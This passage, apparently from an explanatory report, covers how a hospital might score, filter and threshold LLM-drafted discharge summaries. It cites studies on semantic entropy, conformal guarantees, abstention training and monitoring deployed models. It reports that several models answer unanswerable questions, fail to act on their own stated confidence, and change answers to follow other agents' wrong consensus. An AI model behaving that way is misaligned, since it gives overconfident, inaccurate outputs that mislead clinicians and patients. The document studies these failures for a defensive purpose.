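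One reply to the critique is that a score should describe the model's state, so if the model is confidently wrong, the model is at fault, not the score. Chen and colleagues accept that such a score is useful for research, but a hospital needs one that separates right drafts from wrong ones. A stronger reply is that consistency predicts correctness in practice. Kang and colleagues tested scores on Llama 3 8B, a small open model, using 1,000 trivia questions, 1,000 school mathematics questions and requests for biographies. The table gives the AUROC for four of these scores.

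| Score | Trivia | School mathematics | Biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities, weighted by importance | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| Stated confidence | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Classifier on internal activity | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.65 |

On trivia, a right answer had lower semantic entropy than a wrong one about 80% of the time. A likely reason is that a model's answers stay the same when it has learned the relevant fact and vary when it hasn't. Consistency is therefore evidence that an answer to a familiar question is right, and Chen and colleagues overstate their case when they call these methods blind to factual reality.

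Their claim that averages hide the dangerous cases is better supported. Suppose the scores of right and wrong drafts follow two bell curves of equal width, with an AUROC of 0.80. If the hospital accepts false alarms on 10% of good drafts, it catches about 46% of bad ones. With 700 serious errors in 100,000 drafts, specialists would reread about 10,300 drafts to find about 320 errors. If it accepts false alarms on only 0.1% of good drafts, it catches about 3% of the errors, or about 20. Chen and colleagues recommend reporting the share of errors caught at a very low false-alarm rate alongside AUROC.

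Liang and colleagues trained classifiers to predict whether a model's answers were correct. The simplest used only the meanings of 20 sampled answers, and others added token probabilities and then internal activations. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on trivia questions, the AUROC rose from 0.871 with meanings alone to 0.884 with token probabilities and 0.908 with internal activations as well. When they removed the questions on which the model was least confident, all the classifiers became worse at finding the remaining errors. The internal activations helped most with errors the model made confidently.

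The critique is right about repeated errors, and rare diseases are a likely source of them. A system that gives an Addison's patient the usual five-day steroid plan may do so in all ten drafts. The resulting high score can put the draft at the bottom of the specialist's pile, and perhaps nobody will read it closely.

### New domains

The best score for one kind of task may be a poor choice for another. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) compared 46 scores on four tasks: short factual questions, long factual answers, questions about things that don't exist, and writing that must stay faithful to a supplied text. The paper ranked the scores on each task and compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. For the same model on different tasks, τ averaged only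 0.09 to 0.13, which means that about 55% of pairs of scores kept their order, against 50% by chance. Rankings were more similar for different models on the same task, with a τ of 0.66 on short questions but only 0.30 on questions about nonexistent things.

Most scores did moderately well or better on short questions but only slightly better than chance on faithfulness to a supplied text, the task most like writing a discharge summary from a record. For Llama 2 13B, the best predictor of an unfaithful response was its length (AUROC 0.75). The share of responses containing unsupported statements rose from 27% in the shortest fifth to 85% in the longest. The three models are small and date from 2023 because the researchers needed responses that people had already checked for unsupported statements. Newer models may give different results, but the hospital should still check whether its chosen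 score beats a word count.

A score can also miss concept shift because, as Kang and colleagues point out, a model's confidence is fixed at training time. If a guideline changed last month, a model that can't look it up may repeat the old advice as confidently as before.

### Ambiguous and unanswerable questions

Ambiguity in the question, as well as a lack of knowledge, can make answers vary. Suppose ward staff ask when a patient should come back, without saying whether they mean for a blood test or to see the surgeon. If five of ten answers give the date for the test and five give the date for the surgeon, semantic entropy is ln 2, or 0.69. That is close to the 0.80 from the antibiotic question, although all ten answers may be right. Resolving the ambiguity requires asking the staff which visit they meant, since rereading the draft would not reveal it.

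The traditional theory separates uncertainty due to noise or ambiguity from uncertainty due to missing knowledge. A 2025 survey by Kang and colleagues describes proposals to add categories for conversations with language models, such as uncertainty from a prompt that leaves the task unclear or omits information needed for the answer. These categories were still concepts without formulas. The survey's own tests compared each answer with a reference, so its AUROC figures measure how well the scores detect errors, not whether they recognise an ambiguous question.

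A question can also have no answer, because nobody knows it or because the supplied text doesn't contain it. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on three benchmarks of such questions. Before the model wrote anything, they compared its preferences for the first token:

margin = highest score for a token that starts an answer − highest score for a token that starts a refusal.

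The model converts these token scores, called logits, into probabilities. A positive margin means the model leans towards answering. The margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.811 (range 0.640 to 0.913). But it was positive for 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% for one Qwen model to 41% for one Gemma model. Its sign matched whether the model went on to answer in 97.6% of cases, so the models answered most of the unanswerable questions that had a positive margin.

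The models therefore contained useful information about unanswerable questions but often answered anyway. Nguyen and colleagues traced this to a few components, typically about 5% of the total. Some, mostly in earlier layers, made the model more likely to answer. Others, in later layers, made it less likely to answer, but their effect was often too weak. A classifier trained on the activity of these components was right 12.2 percentage points more often than the margin, and wrongly refused answerable questions 2.5 times less often. It also worked on benchmarks it had not been trained on, which is better evidence that it would work in a new domain than a high score in a familiar one.

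### Whether models act on the confidence they state

A model can state low confidence and still answer. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, a study from January, tested whether models take their own stated confidence into account. The prompt offered 1 point for a right answer, 0 for declining and a penalty of λ points for a wrong answer. If c is the probability of being right, the expected score from answering is

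c − (1 − c)λ,

which is at least 0 when c ≥ λ/(1 + λ). With a penalty of 1 point, a model should answer if it is at least 50% confident. With a penalty of 10 it needs 91%, and with a penalty of 100 it needs 99%.

The ten models hardly changed their behaviour as the penalty rose. On Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very difficult questions, GPT-5-mini stated an average confidence of 67% when penalties were 10 or more, but it followed the rule implied by that confidence only 25.6% of the time. The other models followed the rule implied by their confidence between 11.9% and 61.9% of the time. Telling models to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

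A model that reports 99% confidence on every question can follow the rule perfectly by always answering, so high agreement with the rule isn't necessarily a good sign. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest agreement, but its ECE was 0.726. All ten models were badly calibrated on this benchmark, with ECEs from 0.474 to 0.846.

Wang and colleagues also applied the rule outside the model, by discarding answers whose stated confidence was too low. Every model scored better. GPT-5-nano improved most, from −0.688 to −0.004 on a scale that adjusts for the size of the penalty. But declining every question would have scored 0, so none of the ten models did better than a system that never answers. The models failed to act on their stated confidence, which was also too high. The hospital should therefore check the confidence scores against graded drafts, then use ordinary software, rather than the model,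 to withhold drafts.

### The dispute over training models to abstain

Developers can also train a model to abstain, or decline to answer when it would probably be wrong. TruthRL, for example, gives the model 1 point for a right answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer, and adjusts the model to earn more points. Developers can instead leave the model unchanged and withhold answers whose estimated chance of being right is low.

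A fair comparison has to hold the share of questions answered, called coverage, constant. A model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right has fewer wrong answers overall than one that answers 80% and gets 90% right, but it may only be more cautious. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, published in October, therefore matched coverage and split the error rate among answered questions into parts:

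error rate = r₀/c − A − D(1 − c)/c.

Here r₀ is the original model's error rate on all questions and c is coverage. A is the net gain from turning wrong answers into right ones, as a share of the questions answered. D is the share of the withheld questions that the original model would have got wrong.

Suppose a model gets 400 of 1,000 questions wrong, and the developers want it to answer 700. If 84% of the 300 withheld questions would have been wrong, 148 of the 700 answers are wrong, or 21%. If training also corrects a net 35 of those answers, 113 are wrong, or 16%. That drop comes entirely from better answers, though it can look like better abstention.

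Zhang and colleagues found roughly this pattern in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on three sets of factual questions. With TruthRL, the original model would have got 84.3% of the withheld questions wrong. The figure was 84.6% for semantic entropy applied to the untrained model and 59.5% for simple token probabilities. TruthRL still had a lower average error rate than semantic entropy, 26.9% against 31.3%, because the trained model answered better.

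The researchers then trained the same models only to answer correctly and withheld the low-scoring answers afterwards. When the scores came from a classifier on the models' internal activity, this method's error rate at the same coverage was on average 1.5 percentage points lower than TruthRL's across three versions of TruthRL's reward. It did better in 17 of 27 comparisons. The advantage came from Qwen3-8B, a model that reasons step by step. On the other two models, TruthRL did slightly better on average. Training for accuracy also damaged some of the scores, especially for Llama 3.1 8B, so the researchers had to refit the classifier to the retrained model.

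*Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* by Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) makes a better case for training models to decide, before attempting a problem, whether to solve it or pass it to a stronger system. On mathematics problems, a trained Qwen3-4B scored 0.80 on macro F1, a measure that gives both decisions equal weight, compared with 0.75 for semantic entropy and 0.78 for a simpler measure of agreement. The trained model needed about 151 tokens to decide, while the other two methods each needed five complete answers. Its decisions also remained useful on other subjects and datasets.

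Models trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct decisions, kept about 100% of their original problem-solving ability on average. Models fine-tuned to output only the right decision kept an average of 34% of their ability in mathematics and 20% in science. A model fine-tuned this way might recognise more of its limits mainly because it can no longer solve many problems it could solve before.

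The study counted a mathematics problem as solvable if at least one of five attempts was right. That definition is too generous for a hospital, where a doctor receives only one draft. A hospital would have to train on a stricter label, such as five good drafts out of five, and the results might differ.

The two studies are compatible, because training can remove the need to generate repeated answers even if it does little to help pick out wrong ones. Control over coverage may matter more to the hospital than either benefit. When Zhang and colleagues retrained TruthRL with different rewards for declining, its coverage changed by less than 5 percentage points in eight of nine settings. With a separate score, the hospital could withhold more of the transplant clinic's drafts than of other wards' without any retraining.

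## Setting a threshold for release, and why its guarantee can fail

Once each draft has a score, the hospital can choose a threshold and have ordinary software withhold every draft that scores below it. Suppose released drafts go to the ward doctor for the usual reading and signature, while a specialist checks each withheld draft against the full record. A higher threshold leaves fewer errors among the released drafts but gives the specialists more drafts to check.

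### Coverage against error

*When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) weighs coverage against selective risk, which is the error rate among answered cases. Suppose the hospital fixes four possible thresholds before doctors grade 1,000 drafts. The doctors find 80 faulty drafts, meaning drafts that need any correction.

| Drafts released | Faulty drafts among them | Observed error rate | Upper bound on the error rate |
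|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 80 | 8.0% | 10.1% |
| 800 | 32 | 4.0% | 5.8% |
| 600 | 12 | 2.0% | 3.7% |
| 400 | 4 | 1.0% | 2.8% |

When the 200 lowest-scoring drafts are withheld, the specialists who read them find 48 faulty ones, or about one in four. Reducing the number of released drafts from 600 to 400 gives the specialists another 200 to read, but only 8 of those are faulty, or one in 25. The remaining faulty drafts have high scores, so a threshold can exclude them only by withholding nearly everything.

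### An upper bound on the error among released drafts

Suppose the hospital will accept an error rate of at most 5% among released drafts. The threshold that releases 800 seems to qualify, with 4.0%, but another 1,000 drafts might have given a worse figure. Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, therefore choose the most permissive threshold t for which

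B(t; δ/K) ≤ α.

Here α is the highest acceptable error rate, δ is the acceptable chance that the method picks a bad threshold, and K is the number of thresholds it tries. B is an upper confidence bound like the one for the hospital's original test, but with a δ/K chance of being too low.

With δ at 5% and four thresholds, each bound in the table has a 1.25% chance of being too low. Releasing 800 drafts fails because its bound is 5.8%, while releasing 600 passes with a bound of 3.7%. The hospital can then be 95% confident that at most 5% of released drafts will be faulty, as long as future drafts are like the graded ones.

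Each extra threshold is another chance for a bad one to look good by luck, and dividing δ by K keeps the total chance at 5%. The proof also requires the hospital to fix the thresholds before it sees the grades. The algorithm printed in the paper omits both safeguards. It tries every calibration score as a threshold and gives each the full δ, so anyone who copies it won't get the guarantee that Dong and Shinnou prove.

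*SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) avoids the division by testing thresholds in a fixed order, from strictest to most permissive, and stopping at the first failure. Each test can then use the full δ. With this method, the bound for 800 drafts would be 5.3%, so the hospital would still choose 600.

Sometimes no threshold passes. If the hospital demanded an error rate of at most 1%, even 400 released drafts with no faults would have an upper bound of 1.1%, so the method would release nothing. The hospital would then need to grade more drafts or find a better score.

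### Filtering a draft claim by claim

The claim-by-claim scoring that Chen and colleagues studied is part of conformal filtering, which deletes low-scoring claims and releases the rest of the draft.

The hospital first needs a calibration set of summaries whose claims a model has scored and doctors have marked as supported or unsupported. For each summary, it then finds the lowest threshold that would have removed every unsupported claim. This threshold is the highest score among the summary's unsupported claims.

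Suppose the five claims in Mrs K's draft scored 0.97, 0.94, 0.91, 0.72 and 0.55. The last two were the wrong reason for stopping ramipril and the chest X-ray that nobody had ordered. The lowest threshold that removes both is 0.72, since the system keeps only claims that score above the threshold. For a summary with no unsupported claims, the lowest threshold needed is 0.

The hospital does this for all n calibration summaries and takes the

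⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ / n

quantile of the results, where the brackets mean rounding up. With 199 summaries and an α of 0.10, (n + 1)(1 − α) is 200 × 0.9 = 180, so the threshold is the 180th smallest of the 199 values. If that value is 0.86, the system deletes every claim in a new draft that scores 0.86 or less. Mrs K's letter would keep its three correct claims.

The guarantee is that, with a probability of at least 1 − α, every claim left in a new summary is supported. With an α of 0.10, up to one summary in ten may contain an unsupported claim. This 10% limit includes summaries whose only unsupported claims are harmless, so it is less lax than it looks for a hospital where 0.7% of drafts had a serious error.

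### What the 90% is an average of

The guarantee requires the new summary to be exchangeable with the calibration summaries, which means that every order of the 200 summaries is equally likely. This holds if all the summaries are drawn independently at random from the same patients, but it may not hold if the calibration summaries come from last year's patients and the new one from this year's.

If the summaries are exchangeable, the new one is equally likely to occupy any position among the 200, so the threshold it needs has a 180 in 200 chance of being among the 180 smallest. If it is, the hospital's threshold is high enough to remove all the summary's unsupported claims. The proof doesn't depend on the quality of the scores, so the guarantee holds even when they are poor, but the filter then has to delete many correct claims.

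The 90% is an average in two ways. First, it averages over the calibration sets the hospital might have drawn. With 199 summaries, the true share of clean letters for any one threshold will usually be between 86% and 93%, so an unlucky hospital could stay a little below 90% all year. The upper confidence bound in the previous method addresses this risk directly.

It also averages over patients, which matters more for rare cases. Suppose every filtered summary for a patient with a rare disease still contains an unsupported claim. These patients are 3% of the total, so if 92.8% of the other summaries are clean, the overall share is

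0.03 × 0% + 0.97 × 92.8% = 90%.

The guarantee holds exactly even though the filter fails for every patient with a rare disease. Similarly, the 5% limit on faulty drafts could be met even if every released draft about a rare disease were faulty.

The hospital can calibrate a separate threshold for rare diseases, which gives that group its own 90% guarantee. But a random set of 199 summaries would include only about six such patients. With six scores, the threshold would be the one at position ⌈7 × 0.9⌉ = 7, which doesn't exist. By convention the threshold is then infinite, and the filter deletes everything. With an α of 0.10, a group needs at least nine graded summaries to get a finite threshold. With exactly nine, the threshold is the highest score, so one odd case decides it. It would be better to oversample, for example by grading 199 summaries from rare-disease patients alone.

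The 90% for that group would still be an average over many different diseases. Dividing it further soon produces groups with no graded cases. Statisticians have also proved that no method can guarantee 90% for every kind of patient unless it makes assumptions about the data or gives uninformative results.

### Empty and vague letters

An empty output counts as factual, so a letter still counts towards the 90% if the filter has deleted every claim in it. Chen and colleagues found that at strict targets the filter left little useful content, whichever method produced the scores. They recommend reporting the share of outputs that keep at least one claim, and the share of those that contain no false claims. If 40 of 100 letters are empty and 50 of the other 60 contain no false claims, 90% of all the letters count as factual, but only 83% of the non-empty ones do.

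Even a letter with several claims left may be missing the one that matters. The filter can only remove claims, and it could delete a correct instruction to continue a steroid because that claim had a low score. One version of Chen and colleagues' check for enough correct information counts only outputs that passed the check before filtering, so the filter must have caused any failure. The hospital should likewise check each letter for its required items before and after filtering, and send the letter to a specialist if the filter has removed one.

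Goren and colleagues make doubtful claims less specific instead of deleting them. A model generates vaguer versions of each doubtful claim, scores them, and keeps the most specific one that passes the threshold. If a full birth date fails the threshold, for example, the model might keep only the year. On two sets of factual writing tasks with five language models, this method balanced error and retained information better than deletion did. Their summary measure of error across all levels of coverage fell by up to 36%.

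This would suit parts of a discharge summary. "The patient had antibiotics for several days" is still useful to the patient's own doctor. But "she takes a blood thinner" without the name and dose could be worse than a visible gap, because the reader may not realise anything is missing.

### When the scores change

The guarantee covers only new cases whose scores are distributed like those in the calibration set. Chen and colleagues tested this limit by calibrating a filter on human-graded claims by GPT-4 and applying it to claims by small open models. They then repeated the test with calibration claims from the same model as the test claims. With the GPT-4 claims, the share of outputs without false claims could fall below the target, especially when the target was strict, and it fell furthest on mathematics problems. Some scoring methods seemed to withstand the change because they deleted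 many true claims, and their results changed when the researchers switched models again.

In another experiment, the researchers replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the true claims with plausible false ones, and the share of clean outputs fell sharply. Adding enough false claims to the calibration set brought the share back to the target, but the filter then left many more outputs empty. The hospital would also have to know beforehand how many false claims to add.

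Much of the other evidence comes from multiple-choice questions, for which the same quantile rule produces a set of possible answers. The score of an option is 1 minus the probability that the model gives it. The evaluator takes the quantile of the right answers' scores on calibration questions and, for a new question, keeps every option that scores no higher. If the questions are exchangeable, at least 90% of the sets contain the right answer. (Papers on this method call that share coverage, which is a different use of the word.)

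A change in settings can break this guarantee even when the model and the questions stay the same. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) varied the temperature and the quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory. They calibrated eight small models under 12 combinations of these settings, then used them at a temperature of 0.5 with the most compressed number format. On MMLU-Pro, a difficult benchmark of general knowledge, 90.2% of the sets contained the right answer when the settings matched. The average was 63.9% when the settings differed, and 50.8% with the worst calibration setting for each model.

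Changing the temperature after calibration can make the guarantee fail. Suppose a model gives three options probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 at a temperature of 1, and the calibrated rule keeps any option with a probability of at least 0.25. The set contains the first two options. At a temperature of 0.5, the same model gives them probabilities of 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, so the second option drops out. If that option was the right answer, the set no longer contains it, yet the set looks more certain because it has only one option.

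The damage varied widely. On a benchmark of phone commands, average results stayed within a few points of the target. Doula and Mühlhäuser found no simple ordering of settings that predicted the damage. Calibrating under every setting and using the most cautious threshold brought results back to the 90% target in nearly all cases, but with larger sets. The hospital could do this only for settings it knows about, and a supplier may compress a model without telling its customers. The study didn't cover free text, so it doesn't estimate the effect on discharge summaries, but it shows why the hospital should retest after a settings change.

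Other text in the prompt can have a similar effect. Hu and Su (2026), in *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, calibrated four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on questions that each model answered alone. When the same questions came with a conversation in which other agents all gave the same wrong answer, the share of prediction sets containing the right answer fell from 90% to 74%. The share rose above 90% when the other agents were right or disagreed with one another.

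Hu and Su also combined the four models into one system. The share of its sets that contained the right answer fell to 76% overall, but the result was again worse for some questions. Among those where the system was unsure but its sets had still usually contained the right answer, the share fell from 87% to 47%.

Such a system might answer on its own when the set contains only one option and otherwise pass the question to a person. When the other agents changed the combined system's top choice from right to wrong, the set shrank to only the wrong answer in 12% of cases, so no person would have seen the question. For the largest single model tested, with 32 billion parameters, the figure was 71%. A hospital that lets its drafting model read another model's suggested diagnosis should therefore calibrate with those suggestions in the prompt, including some wrong ones.

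Recalibrating on questions with wrong answers from other agents brought the share back to 90%, but only because the system passed almost all of those questions to people. It answered just 3.6% of them by itself, compared with 44.6% of questions before the other agents were added.

### Thresholds tested on unfamiliar data

Saeed and colleagues tested how reliable an upper confidence bound is under shift. Their models chose answers from a fixed list, such as the possible topics of a customer's message. They set thresholds for a 10% error rate using familiar data and two deliberately different datasets, then ran 27 tests on each of two small models with other kinds of shift. The error rate exceeded 10% in five tests for the smaller model and three for the larger one. To keep errors at this level, the systems withheld 62% of cases for the smaller model and 44% for the larger one.

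Rules that released an answer only when a conformal set contained one option did worse, with error rates above 10% in 14 and 9 tests. Part of this excess can occur even when the conformal guarantee holds, because the guarantee covers the share of all sets that contain the right answer, and the error rate among single-option sets can be much higher. A hospital that wants to limit errors among released drafts should choose a method that controls the error rate among those drafts.

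No threshold would have helped with some of the new data. On two datasets with many options, the smaller model got 30% to 60% of its decisions wrong even among the 5% it was most confident about. In a separate test, the researchers removed the right option from the list, so every answer was wrong. The smaller model still answered 64% of the time and the larger one 83%. Saeed and colleagues state that no guarantee is possible for a shift that the calibration data don't represent.

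### Reweighting the calibration cases

If the new inputs differ from the calibration set in a known way, the hospital can give more weight to the calibration cases that resemble them. It can use the same kind of weight, w, as in its corrected error rate, with the calibration set in place of the test set. Each calibration case then counts for

w_i / (Σ w_j + w_new),

where w_new is the weight of the new case. The new case's own share goes to an infinite threshold, because nobody yet knows what threshold it needs. The hospital adds up the shares from the smallest threshold upwards until they reach 1 − α. If all weights are 1, this gives the ordinary rule.

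Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, estimate the weights by converting prompts into embeddings and training a classifier to tell old prompts from new ones, which doesn't require graded answers for the new prompts. They tested the method on 16 open models with multiple-choice questions from 17 subjects, calibrating on one subject and testing on another. With ordinary calibration, several models missed the 90% target for more than half of the subject pairs. Reweighting raised median coverage for every model, with the most improvement where ordinary calibration had performed worst, and enlarged the prediction sets only modestly.

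Reweighting works only if the right answer to a given input hasn't changed, so it can't correct for a changed guideline. Inputs with similar embeddings must also have similar score distributions. If transplant records resemble kidney records but the model is much more overconfident about them, the threshold will be too low even though the weights look reasonable. Reweighting also can't repair the failure that Hu and Su found, because the questions were the same before and after, so every weight is 1.

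It also needs calibration cases that resemble the new ones. Suppose the weights of the hospital's 199 summaries add up to 20, and a transplant patient has a weight of 5. That patient's share is 5/25, or 20%, which exceeds the 10% limit set by α, so the threshold is infinite and the filter deletes the whole letter. Withholding the letter is right when there is no evidence, but the hospital could have done that without the calculation.

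To avoid such results, Lin and colleagues replace w_new with the largest weight in the calibration set. What matters then is the effective number of calibration cases,

(Σ w)² / Σ w²,

which is small when a few cases have most of the weight. With an α of 0.10, the threshold is always infinite if this number is below 9 and always finite if it is at least 81. In between, it depends on how the weight is spread.

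This change has a drawback when no calibration case resembles the new ones. If all 199 summaries are equally unlike a transplant patient's, each might get a weight of 0.01. The largest weight is then also 0.01, so the effective number is 199 and the method returns the ordinary threshold. Lin and colleagues expect their method to become more cautious when all the weights are low, but with this default setting only the ratios between weights affect the threshold. Their proof subtracts an amount from the 90% for differences in how the scores behave, but the hospital couldn't calculate that amount without graded transplant summaries, and with those it could calibrate directly.

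### What happens to the withheld drafts

If the hospital uses the threshold that released 600 of 1,000 drafts, it will withhold about 40,000 drafts a year. At ten minutes each, checking them would take nearly 6,700 hours, a year's work for about four doctors. If the specialists have only 1,500 hours, they can spend only about two minutes on each draft unless the hospital withholds fewer. The hospital should work out how many drafts its specialists can read properly before it promises an error rate.

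The promised rate also leaves out whatever the specialists miss. In the calibration set, 68 of the 400 withheld drafts were faulty, which suggests 6,800 a year. If specialists catch 80% of these, 1,360 faulty letters will get past them, more than the 1,200 or so among the 60,000 released drafts. If they catch only half, 3,400 will get past them. The total error rate is then about 4.6%, even though the rate among released drafts is still 2%. (The ward doctors would catch some of the errors in released drafts when they sign.)

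Catching 80% is hard. Even the careful second audit of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks flagged only 83% of the tasks that the first had flagged. A specialist who has two minutes to check a fluent draft against a long record will probably do worse.

Automation bias is likely to do more harm with released drafts than with withheld ones. About one withheld draft in six is faulty, so specialists find errors often enough to keep looking. Only about one released draft in 50 is faulty, and ward doctors know these drafts have passed a check. If this makes them read less carefully, more errors could reach patients than before the hospital introduced the threshold. The hospital shouldn't label released drafts "verified". The reading times it already records would show whether doctors have started to skim them.

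The hospital can measure how many errors its specialists catch by planting drafts with known faults in their queue and removing those drafts before anyone sends them. If specialists catch 45 of 60 planted faults, the estimated catch rate is 75%, with a 95% interval from about 62% to 85%. The planted faults should include omissions and plausible wrong doses, because a misspelt drug name would be too easy to spot. The specialists should know that the hospital does this, but not which drafts it has altered.

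### Financial regulators' doubts about human review

In February 2026, firms told the Bank of England that the "human-in-the-loop" model, in which a person checks or approves what a system does, was breaking down as they used AI on a larger scale (Jakubowski, 2026, *BoE told 'human-in-the-loop' model is breaking down as AI scales*). Firms have an interest in being allowed to check less, but executives at the Bank and at the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation between countries, expressed similar doubts in May, suggesting that retaining overall accountability was more important (Alexander, 2026, *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*).

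Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, addressed the question in *Agents of change* (2026), a speech to a European Central Bank forum in June. Computer Weekly quotes her view that relying on a person to oversee every action by an AI agent is "unlikely to be realistic", and that firms may need more sophisticated governance. Her examples were agents that shop and trade.

The objection is convincing for trading, because a person approving each order would either remove the speed that makes the agent useful or approve thousands an hour without reading them. It is weaker for a discharge summary, which can wait ten minutes and which a doctor has to sign anyway. Accountability also doesn't replace review. Making a medical director responsible for 100,000 letters gives the director a strong reason to fund good checks, but it doesn't correct a wrong dose in any one letter.

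Other supervisors still give human review a prominent place. CeFPro's *Regulators Turn Up Heat on Banks' AI Controls* (2026), a trade summary, lists human oversight among the controls that US bank examiners are watching most closely, together with "kill switches" and limits on what models can do. Hu and Su also cite earlier research in which a group of agents sometimes agreed on a wrong answer, and a conformal rule stopped 81.9% of those cases and passed them to a person. That figure doesn't measure how many of the errors the person would have corrected.

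The case for human review is strongest where there are no graded drafts to calibrate on. A transplant specialist can phone the ward about an odd dose and recognise a kind of mistake that no earlier draft contained. Reading all 2,000 drafts from the new clinic each year would take specialists about 330 hours. They could grade each draft as they read it, and after about five weeks the hospital would have the 199 graded summaries it needs to set the clinic's own threshold.

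## When a validated system must be evaluated again

The hospital's evidence covers only one configuration, one group of patients and one use, so the hospital sets re-evaluation checkpoints, which are dates or events at which staff must test the system again. It writes them down before release, because ward staff waiting for a new version will rarely ask for a delay.

| Checkpoint | Test |
|---|---|
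| Before release | The full procedure, with 600 graded drafts and the acceptance criterion |
| On a schedule | A graded random sample every month and a new random test set every year |
| New model version, prompt, retrieved data, tools or settings | A regression test on the old and new configurations, then a new calibration of the confidence threshold |
| New user group or new use | Graded cases from that group or use, then a limited release |
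| Shift alarm | Graded drafts from the records that set off the alarm |
| Incident | Repeated runs of the failed case and of similar cases, before and after the fix |

A regression test reruns old cases on a changed system to check whether anything that worked has stopped working. Cases from past incidents belong in this test but not in the random sample used to estimate the error rate, because the hospital chose them for having failed.

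Pan and colleagues want organisations to document every change to a prompt, policy, model, tool or workflow and to retest the affected parts, but it can be hard to tell which parts are affected. On 16 April 2026 Anthropic added an instruction to Claude Code, its programming tool, that limited the text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100. Weeks of internal tests had shown no loss of quality. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, scores later fell by 3% on one test in a broader set, and the company removed the instruction on 20 April. Few people would have expected a length limit to make the code worse. If the hospital tells its system to write shorter letters, it should rerun all 600 cases, including those whose letters were already short.

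### Why a calendar is not enough

Certavixx Technologies' *Response to Consultation*, sent to the Financial Stability Board, argues against reviews at fixed dates because they come too late when a new model version changes a system's behaviour overnight and are needlessly frequent when the system stays the same. It proposes that firms instead reassess a system after defined events, such as a vendor's update, a new permission or a different population.

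Suppose a change raises the rate of serious errors in the hospital's system from 0.7% to 2.1% at a random point in the year. If the hospital tests the system once a year, the next test comes six months after the change on average. In that time, the system writes about 700 more drafts with serious errors than it would have without the change.

A monthly sample shortens the delay only if it is large enough. If doctors grade 50 drafts a month, they should expect about one serious error at the higher rate, and they would find none in about a third of months. If they grade 200 drafts and four or more serious errors trigger an alarm, the hospital has about a 60% chance of noticing the change in the first full month, but it should also expect a false alarm about once every year and a half. Grading 200 drafts takes two doctors a combined 67 hours or so.

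No official text tells the hospital which interval to choose. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, published in March as NIST AI 800-4, drew on three workshops and 87 papers to describe how organisations monitor AI after release. They sort the work into six categories:

- functionality, or whether the system still works as intended
- operations, or whether the service stays consistent
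- human factors, or how people and the system interact
- security
- compliance
- large-scale impacts

Workshop participants asked how long the interval between evaluations should be, whether "continuous" monitoring really has to be continuous, and whether to schedule evaluations by date or in response to events. Rao and colleagues list these as open questions, along with what should trigger a re-evaluation and when an organisation can stop. They also found that practitioners often lack the correct answers they need to test a system in live use, because those answers can be late, costly or unavailable. The workshops spent proportionally more time on human factors, such as how long the hospital's doctors spend reading each draft, than the literature did, which could mean that researchers have neglected the subject.

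Monitoring of this kind detects a change after it has done some harm. Re-evaluating the system in response to a specific event can prevent the harm, but only if the hospital learns of the event.

### Changes that the supplier does not announce

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) defines a silent update as a change that materially affects what users see and that the supplier does not publicly disclose. The model may stay the same while the supplier changes a safety filter, its own instructions to the model, or the rule for choosing which version answers which request.

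Nine companies that sell access to their own models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, were scored on how much outsiders can find out about those models. All nine offer dated or numbered model names, but only five document a name that customers can use to stay on one version. Other names are aliases, which the company can switch to a newer model. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases in nineteen months. Eight companies publish release notes, which cover launches and prices more reliably than changes in the behaviour of existing models.

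None of the nine gives outsiders a way to verify that the model answering their requests is the one used in the published safety tests. One person did the scoring, though a co-author audited the evidence. The study measures disclosure rather than how often models change. Still, the hospital can't treat a supplier's published evaluation as evidence about the model it rents.

A dated name doesn't guarantee that the model is unchanged either. *LLMmap*, a method for identifying models, can tell 42 versions apart with more than 95% accuracy from eight questions, so it can help detect when a supplier has swapped one model for another. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) covers a subtler case, in which the supplier still considers the model the same but has changed its configuration.

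The hospital should also run a regression test if it moves to another host, even when the model's name is identical. Abraham and Bucknall point out that Microsoft's Azure service runs OpenAI models with default content filters that OpenAI's own service does not apply.

Sometimes the supplier doesn't know about the change. In August 2025 a routing error began to send 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers. A routine adjustment on 29 August increased the number of misrouted requests, which reached 16% in the worst hour on 31 August. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes this fault and two others that overlapped with it. The company's usual evaluations didn't detect the damage, partly because the model often recovers from isolated mistakes, and users' complaints were at first hard to distinguish from normal feedback. A contract requiring notice of changes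 would not have helped, because Anthropic couldn't report the faults until it found them.

### What measurements of hosted models show

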